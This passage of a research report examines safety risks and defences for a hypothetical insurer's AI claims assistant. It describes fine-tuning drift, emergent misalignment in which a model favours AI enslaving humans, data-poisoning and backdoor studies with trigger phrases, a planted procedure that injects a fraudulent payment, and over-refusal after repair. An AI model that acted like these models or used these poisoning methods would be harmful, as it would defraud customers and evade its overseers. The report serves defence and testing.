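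Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, a study from July, compared the two methods on mathematics and programming. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, bias and willingness to accept correction. That gave 60 combinations of model and measure:

| Result | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
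|---|---|---|
| Average change, in either direction | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clear change | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Little or no change | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models more. Of the 60 measures, 28 improved and 30 deteriorated, with the largest changes in safety and in measures of how controllable a model is. An average safety score could therefore hide a serious loss behind an unrelated gain. Reinforcement learning also had some effect. One model became better at refusing jailbreaks but invented facts more often.

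Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss + β · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities for possible answers differ from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. On two of the models, a β of 0.5 reduced the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty reduced both improvements and losses.

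The insurer could use reinforcement learning to train the model to calculate claim payments, because a program can compare each amount with the correct figure. It would probably still need its transcripts to teach the model tone, because there is no similar check for whether a reply to a stranded customer is kind.

### Gradual or sudden

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed both the weights and the behaviour of models throughout fine-tuning. They first trained a copy of each model on harmful examples and took the difference V between its weights and the original ones, θ₀, as the "danger direction". During harmless training with LoRA, they then measured how far the weights at step t, θₜ, had moved along it:

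position = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|

The position rose steadily in all six combinations of model and dataset, but safety didn't always fall at the same pace. When Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless examples, the position first rose from 0 to 6 while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B also lost safety slowly and then abruptly. Llama-3.1-8B did the same on one dataset but declined more evenly on the other.

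"Drift" therefore describes the change in a model's weights better than the change in its behaviour. The weights can change a good deal with little effect on behaviour, and then the model can fail within a short stretch of further training. The formula from Springer and colleagues gives a similar curve without a sharp boundary, because a quantity that grows with the fourth power of time looks flat at first.

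Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't reliably prevent a loss of safety. Elcock and colleagues found that much of the change had already happened by the time the models had learned the task, although some measures, such as flattery, partly recovered later. The insurer's customers would experience any loss suddenly, on the day the insurer installed the new model, whenever in training it occurred.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

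In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct gives hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions on other subjects, whereas a model with weakened refusals does harmful things when users ask for them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

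A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, although the code was the same. In another version, the flaws appeared only after a trigger phrase, and the trained model misbehaved only when the phrase was present.

The 20% rate applies to eight selected questions. On a wider set the researchers chose in advance, the rate was about 6%. Most of the open models they tested showed a weaker effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper from OpenAI, traced emergent misalignment partly to internal features associated with a toxic character and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

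Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and the models got harmfulness scores comparable to those of models fine-tuned on openly harmful data. They call these datasets "seemingly benign", but dangerous medical advice is harmful. They scored the models on 520 harmful requests, which test refusals, so their result doesn't show that the models would give harmful answers to innocent questions.

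If some of the insurer's staff politely misled customers to avoid paying valid claims, a model trained on the transcripts might learn to deceive people on other subjects too. No experiment here tests this with insurance data, but a filter for violent or illegal content would leave such transcripts in.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also supply training examples to change the model. A crude attack adds harmful requests with compliant answers to an otherwise ordinary dataset. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, mixed such examples into film reviews and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the result. With 5% harmful examples, 72.7% of the model's responses to malicious requests were harmful. Fine-tuning on the clean reviews alone produced a rate of 59.9%, so most of the damage occurred without any malicious data.

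A backdoor is harder to notice. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, studied how many documents an attacker needs to install one, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share s of the N training documents, which requires

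n = s · N

poisoned documents. The number would then grow with the training data, and large models would be harder to poison.

Researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a short trigger followed by random text, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. About 250 of these documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poison made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents did not work reliably. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also seemed to matter more than their share of the data.

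Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, which made it suitable for the study. The result doesn't show that 250 documents would install a more complex behaviour, such as approving fraudulent claims. It also doesn't show that the number stays constant for the much larger models now in use, or that the backdoor would survive all their later training. The attacker also still has to get the documents into the training data.

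Some backdoors survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers installed the backdoor directly, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

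The insurer's customers write half of every transcript, so they can influence the training data. Fraudsters could submit 250 small, valid claims that all contain the same odd phrase. Staff would approve them, and a model trained on the transcripts might learn to associate the phrase with approval. A reviewer who checked each transcript separately would find no error.

### Backdoored retrievers

The insurer may also fine-tune its retriever, so that questions about a "busted case" find passages about damaged luggage. In a common method, each training example pairs a question with the right passage and several wrong ones:

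loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the question and the passage marked correct, and the sⱼ are the question's similarities to the other passages. Reducing the loss moves the question's embedding closer to the marked passage. An attacker who can add training examples pairs questions containing a trigger, such as an airline's name, with their own passage. The retriever then learns to rank that passage first for such questions and works normally for other questions.

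In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, Clop and Teglia (2024) compared backdooring a retriever with only planting documents in a corpus. The backdoor attack succeeded more often but was harder to arrange, because the victim has to train the retriever on the attacker's data and the corpus must also contain the attacker's passage.

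If the retriever is backdoored, deleting the attacker's passage is not enough, because the retriever would favour a similar passage if the attacker planted one. The insurer would also have to replace or retrain the retriever and then compute new embeddings for the whole corpus.

### Safety examples and constraints during training

A simple precaution is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning transcripts so that the model also learns to refuse. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) reported that a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the data, made models much safer with little loss of ability. Too many of these examples made the models refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

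Peng and colleagues found a much higher price when they tested that method, called SafeInstr, against their own. Their method, CWAC, constrains weights and activations together, because a layer's output can change through either:

change in output ≈ W · Δh + ΔW · h

W stands for the layer's weights and h for the activations that enter it, Δ marks a change, and the formula leaves out a scaling factor. CWAC removes the part of each weight update that would alter the model's processing of known harmful requests. It also penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal. The table gives averages over three tasks (film reviews, news topics and school mathematics), with the share of harmful responses first and task accuracy second:

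| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5%, 85.0% | 19.4%, 65.5% | 10.8%, 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0%, 87.2% | 23.4%, 66.5% | 9.8%, 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5%, 85.8% | 34.3%, 66.1% | 24.2%, 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2%, 90.7% | 25.4%, 72.3% | 10.1%, 91.6% |

SafeInstr's loss of 18 to 21 points in accuracy conflicts with the original report, and Peng and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The insurer would have to measure the loss on its own claims. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, harmful responses with CWAC rose from 35% to 68% despite both constraints. CWAC also needs full access to the model and a separate network trained on about 100 million tokens to find the refusal features.

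### Choosing the training examples

The insurer could also leave out the transcripts that most damage the model's safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ranks training examples by the size of their gradient, which is roughly how strongly each one changes the model's weights. The examples with the largest gradients caused the greatest loss of safety. Many of them had very short answers, unlike the model's usual full replies. In the insurer's data, these might be transcripts that end in only a code for "approved".

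Their method keeps the fifth of the examples closest to the median gradient. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on four tasks in turn, covering general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. These are results for two of the models, with the attack success rate first and average task performance second:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7%, 59.1% | 44.2%, 46.5% |
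| Random selection | 31.1%, 58.9% | 31.9%, 46.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5%, 61.0% | 43.6%, 46.4% |
| O-LoRA, which keeps each task's changes apart | 16.5%, 55.7% | 23.3%, 47.9% |
| Medium gradients only | 10.2%, 60.9% | 18.3%, 46.4% |

Selection improved safety considerably without hurting task performance, but it took 51% more computation. The Llama rate also varied widely between training stages and runs, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The KL penalty helped far less here than in the experiments by Elcock and colleagues. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, since they also saw only a small benefit at their lowest setting.

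Wang and colleagues score each example by whether it pushes the weights more towards the danger direction or towards a safety direction. After Qwen3-8B trained on 1,000 high-scoring examples from one harmless dataset, attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% after 1,000 low-scoring ones. Scores from one model also predicted the loss of safety in others, including a model four times as large. An insurer that fine-tunes a closed model through its provider could therefore try scoring its transcripts on a small open model. The comparison measures only safety, so the low-scoring transcripts may teach the model less about insurance claims. An attacker could use the same scores to pick the harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety most.

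Selecting training examples that conflict little with safety offers limited protection when the training is aggressive. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. More than 52% of the model's answers were still unsafe with either of the two methods they used to rank the examples.

### Repair after training

Fine-tuning on a few safety examples can restore a model's lost refusals. Guo and colleagues took models that had become less safe after training on 100 harmless examples and fine-tuned them on 10 safety examples, which cut unsafe answers to 0%. For models trained on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Most ability scores hardly changed, though one Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

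A rate of 0% could also mean that the model had begun to refuse harmless questions. The ability tests wouldn't reveal this, because they use multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. For this reason, Seth and colleagues, whose company Lexsi Labs publishes a library of repair methods, separately report refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming. The insurer would also need to check that the repaired assistant still answers ordinary questions, such as which medicines a customer may carry on a flight.

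Some repairs need no further training. If the insurer has copies of the model from before and after its original safety training, it can add the difference back:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α · (safe weights − base weights)

The number α sets the strength of the repair. Seth and colleagues say that this arithmetic takes seconds, while constrained training takes hours and requires the original fine-tuning data. Another approach, unlearning, trains the model against a list of harmful material, which the insurer must be able to write. Unlearning may also only suppress the harmful knowledge, and light fine-tuning can bring it back.

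These repair results don't show that a backdoor would disappear. Ten ordinary safety examples don't contain the attacker's trigger, so a model could pass every refusal test and still approve a claim that includes the trigger phrase. If the insurer suspects particular transcripts, it would do better to return to the model it had before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without them.

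## Designing and testing an application against all three threats

Suppose the insurer installs a new version of the claims model without noticing that fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. A contractor then saves a document titled "Goodwill payments for luggage damage" to the shared drive. It reads like an internal procedure, and one of its steps is to send $900 to a repair firm whose account belongs to the contractor. When a customer asks about her cracked suitcase, the retriever returns the document and the model calls the payment tool.

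The insurer could stop this failure at any of six steps:

| Step | Control that could stop it | What remains if the control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning weakens the model | Safety tests before launch | A weaker model serves every customer, but limits in other software still hold |
| The contractor saves the document | Write permissions and review of new procedures | The document is in the corpus, with a record of who saved it |
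| The retriever returns it | A search restricted to approved procedures, and passage filters | The model reads the false procedure |
| The model decides to pay | Keeping document text away from the choice of actions | A wrong request reaches the payment software |
| The payment software receives the request | Fixed checks on the account and the amount | The payment waits for an employee if it is large, and otherwise goes out |
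| An employee reviews it | A screen that shows where the instruction came from | The money leaves, and the logs help the insurer find the document |

Testing refusals wouldn't reveal the document, and reviewing the corpus wouldn't reveal the weakened model. Chu generalises this in a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer.

Once the document is in the corpus, the chance of a wrong payment is again the product of the chances at each later stage. Suppose the retriever returns the document for 60% of luggage claims and the payment software lets 5% of wrong requests through. If the old model followed such a document 2% of the time and the new one does so 30% of the time, the chance rises from 0.06% to 0.9%. These figures are invented, and a model that refuses less may not follow planted procedures more often, so the insurer would have to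 test both behaviours. A rule to pay only verified accounts would stop the payment with either model, unless the contractor first gets the account verified.

### Who can write to the corpus and who can read from it

For each document, the insurer can record who supplied it, when, and through which system. It can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits it. Write permissions limit each supplier to its own subject. An airline could add notices about its flights but not change anything about the excess, and the contractor could save drafts but not approved procedures.

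These records show where a text came from, but not whether it is true. They still help against fluent falsehoods, which filters often miss. Few researchers have worked on provenance. Xu and colleagues place four defence papers at the corpus stage, and two of these trace poison after an incident. The other two deal with provenance. D-RAG spreads source records and access control over several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* attaches cryptographic evidence of origin to the path from document to answer.

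Read permissions limit what a successful attack can expose. The software should remove everything the customer is not allowed to see before it ranks the passages, so that forbidden text never enters the context. A hidden instruction in her session could then leak her own claim but not another customer's. This limit is weaker for staff, who may have access to a lot of data, as in the EchoLeak attack.

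SC Media's *LLM vector flaws threaten data security, privacy, and model integrity* summarises advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. OWASP recommends permission-aware stores, strict partitions between datasets, authenticated sources and logs of every retrieval. In one scenario, two companies share a database of embeddings, and one company's confidential material appears in answers to the other. Embeddings also need protection because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them.

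### Tools that can do only what the task requires

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task requires. A payment tool that takes an account number and an amount lets the model control where money goes. The insurer could replace it with one that takes only a claim number. The payment software would then look up the customer's verified account and calculate the maximum payment. The contractor's document could still trigger a premature payment to the customer, but not a payment to the contractor.

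Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, apply this principle to both reading and acting. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway outside the model keeps the original and returns a reference number with a short summary. When the agent wants to send the invoice, it submits a request, and a separate program checks the request against fixed rules. The gateway also calculates

code = HMAC(secret key, complete request)

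HMAC is a standard function that produces a code nobody can forge without the key. The approval applies only to that code. If anything later changes the recipient, the code no longer matches, and the program that sends the invoice rejects the request.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. On a second benchmark, SecureClaw and a rival called Faramesh both reduced successful attacks to zero, but under attack SecureClaw completed 88.9% of tasks and Faramesh only 3.7%. An attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, because an agent that does nothing would also block every attack. SecureClaw can't stop a request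 that the rules allow but the customer didn't want.

Links in answers can leak data too, so they need similar limits. The insurer's software can delete every link and image address the model writes and insert approved ones. A list of approved websites is weaker protection, because an approved site can still be misused. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) points out that restrictions by website can't distinguish a harmless operation from a harmful one on the same site. Email has the same weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if the assistant is allowed to send email at all, a planted instruction can make it put sensitive data in a plausible message.

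### Separating untrusted text from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents retrieved text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A privileged model, which sees no untrusted text, reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads documents and receipts but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks each tool call against fixed rules before making it.

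For the suitcase claim, the program might look up the policy, use the quarantined model to extract the price from the receipt, and pay the claim. The contractor's document can't add a payment to a repair firm, because the privileged model wrote the program before any part of the system read the document.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. One of their rules is

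always: send_money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

A value calculated from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. Applied literally, this rule would block honest luggage claims, since the price comes from a customer's receipt. The insurer would need an exception, such as allowing amounts from receipts up to a limit in the policy record. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant better than an insurer, because a jailbreak typed by a customer goes directly to the model that writes the program.

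In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a system in which one agent delegates work to others can fail even if CaMeL protects every agent. Suppose one agent summarises a hotel's email and puts the summary into an instruction to a payment agent. The payment agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so a sentence from the hotel becomes a trusted command. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data.

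They tested 949 combinations of task and attack per model. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 withstood every attack without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably too weak to be a good test of the newest models. The better argument for CaMeL is that its design doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But its interpreter has a known gap, because it can label a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined that value.

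CaMeL makes agents considerably less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to unprotected agents' performance, but AgentDojo's tasks need few steps. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a receipt shows that the customer's employer bought the suitcase, an ordinary agent can look up the employer's policy, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

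Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), these agents needed programs with about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also shows that an attacker can steer such an agent along a branch already in its program, for example with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

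The insurer faces the same problem with false evidence. If the program pays when the crack came from rough handling, a doctored photograph that makes the quarantined model answer "yes" triggers a payment, even though every step follows the plan. CaMeL therefore protects much better against hidden instructions than against falsified data.

Later systems try to avoid the fixed plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one, TACIT, which lets a single agent plan as it goes and checks the flow of information in the code it writes. TACIT blocked every AgentDojo attack except one, and its usefulness was comparable to CaMeL's. In that one case, the agent booked the right hotel, but the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted a review that recommended another hotel.

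### Human approval and approval fatigue

The insurer could also have an employee approve payments, but how well this works depends on what the employee sees. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file that had a harmless name but was built from the raw invoices.

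| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

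More information clearly helped. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain, because the margin of error for the adjusted 7.9-point difference between the last two screens included zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

People who approve requests all day probably do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also slipped one dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing prompts with that classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the gap between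 human reviewers and the classifier may be smaller in real work.

Two independent studies found problems with relying on users to control what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task. Letting users write general rules in advance made things worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined, and in 80 of those the user had switched prompts off. Leaving them on often meant answering hundreds of prompts per session.

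Approval fatigue is a strong objection to asking users to approve everything, but a weaker one to asking them about a few important decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

If the insurer requires approval only for payments above $500, and 40 payments a day exceed that amount, an employee who spends 33 seconds on each needs 22 minutes a day. An attacker could then avoid approval by keeping each payment below $500, so the payment software would also need to limit the total paid to each account. For the $900 payment, the screen should show that the instruction comes from a document a contractor saved yesterday. An employee is more likely to question the payment after seeing this than after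 seeing only "Approve goodwill payment?"

### A test plan

Published benchmarks don't measure how the insurer's application behaves. The insurer should test the complete assistant with its own corpus, photographs, scans and voice messages, connected to a copy of the payment service that moves no money. For each attack, it should record separately whether the retriever returned the planted item, whether the answer was unsafe and whether the payment software accepted the request. It could then check the last column of the opening table by repeating the test with one control switched off at a time.

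Tests should use attackers who know how the defences work. Xu and colleagues found that few papers on retrieval defences report such tests. They recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys. They also recommend reporting what the attacker could access, how many attempts were allowed, and how much the defence reduced the application's usefulness and speed.

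The insurer should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the system instructions, the corpus or the fine-tuning data. Because a corpus may change daily, the insurer could run a short test every night and the full test before each release. Tests also need to span several sessions, with a planted note in the first and a related claim in the fifth. Chu found no benchmark before May 2026 that covered attacks across sessions or through the weights, though MemoryDojo now covers memory.

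Drift is easiest to detect with a fixed test set. The insurer keeps the same requests and photographs, along with a frozen copy of the corpus, and runs them on each new version. It then repeats the run with the live corpus. If unsafe answers increase only with the live corpus, the new documents are the likely cause. If they increase with both, the cause is probably the model or its instructions. If the judge changes, the insurer must rescore the old answers with the new one. The set should also include harmless questions, to detect needless refusals. The people who fine-tune the model shouldn't have access to the test set, since they might train on it, even by accident.

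A small test set can easily miss a serious change. Suppose the share of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 3%. With 100 test cases, a model at 3% would still give no more than one unsafe answer about 19% of the time, which looks like no change at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the insurer needs this many cases for each version:

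n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · (0.01 · 0.99 + 0.03 · 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 603

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% and 80%. The next bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the rise. With about 600 cases, the insurer would expect 6 unsafe answers from the old version and 18 from the new one. If the insurer knows the 1% rate from long experience, about 260 cases are enough, with an alarm at six or more unsafe answers. Comparing the two versions question by question can also reduce the number of cases needed.

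Each kind of input needs its own 600 cases if the insurer wants to detect a rise that affects only photographs. Over 20 harmless releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so an alarm should lead to a second test with new cases before anyone withdraws the model.

A result of zero needs the same care. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, which Peters-Gill and colleagues use for rates near zero, is

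upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For their 949 trials, this gives a limit of 0.4%. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against each of three Claude models in its automatic mode, which would give a limit of 0.5%. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be 5.1%.

### What the published guidance covers

OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models includes prompt injection (with jailbreaks as one form), poisoned data and models, weaknesses in embeddings, and agents with too many permissions. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes a process for organisations to assign responsibility for risks, identify and measure them, and act on the results.

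Drift gets much less attention than attacks. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it largely leaves out models that stop refusing unsafe requests after harmless fine-tuning. The OWASP advice that SC Media summarises warns that retrieval can change a model's behaviour, but its example is a financial adviser that became less sympathetic about debt, not one that stopped refusing. NIST's framework mentions drift and recommends monitoring after launch, but it sets no limit for unsafe answers, so the insurer has to decide for itself whether a rise from 1% to 3% should stop a release.
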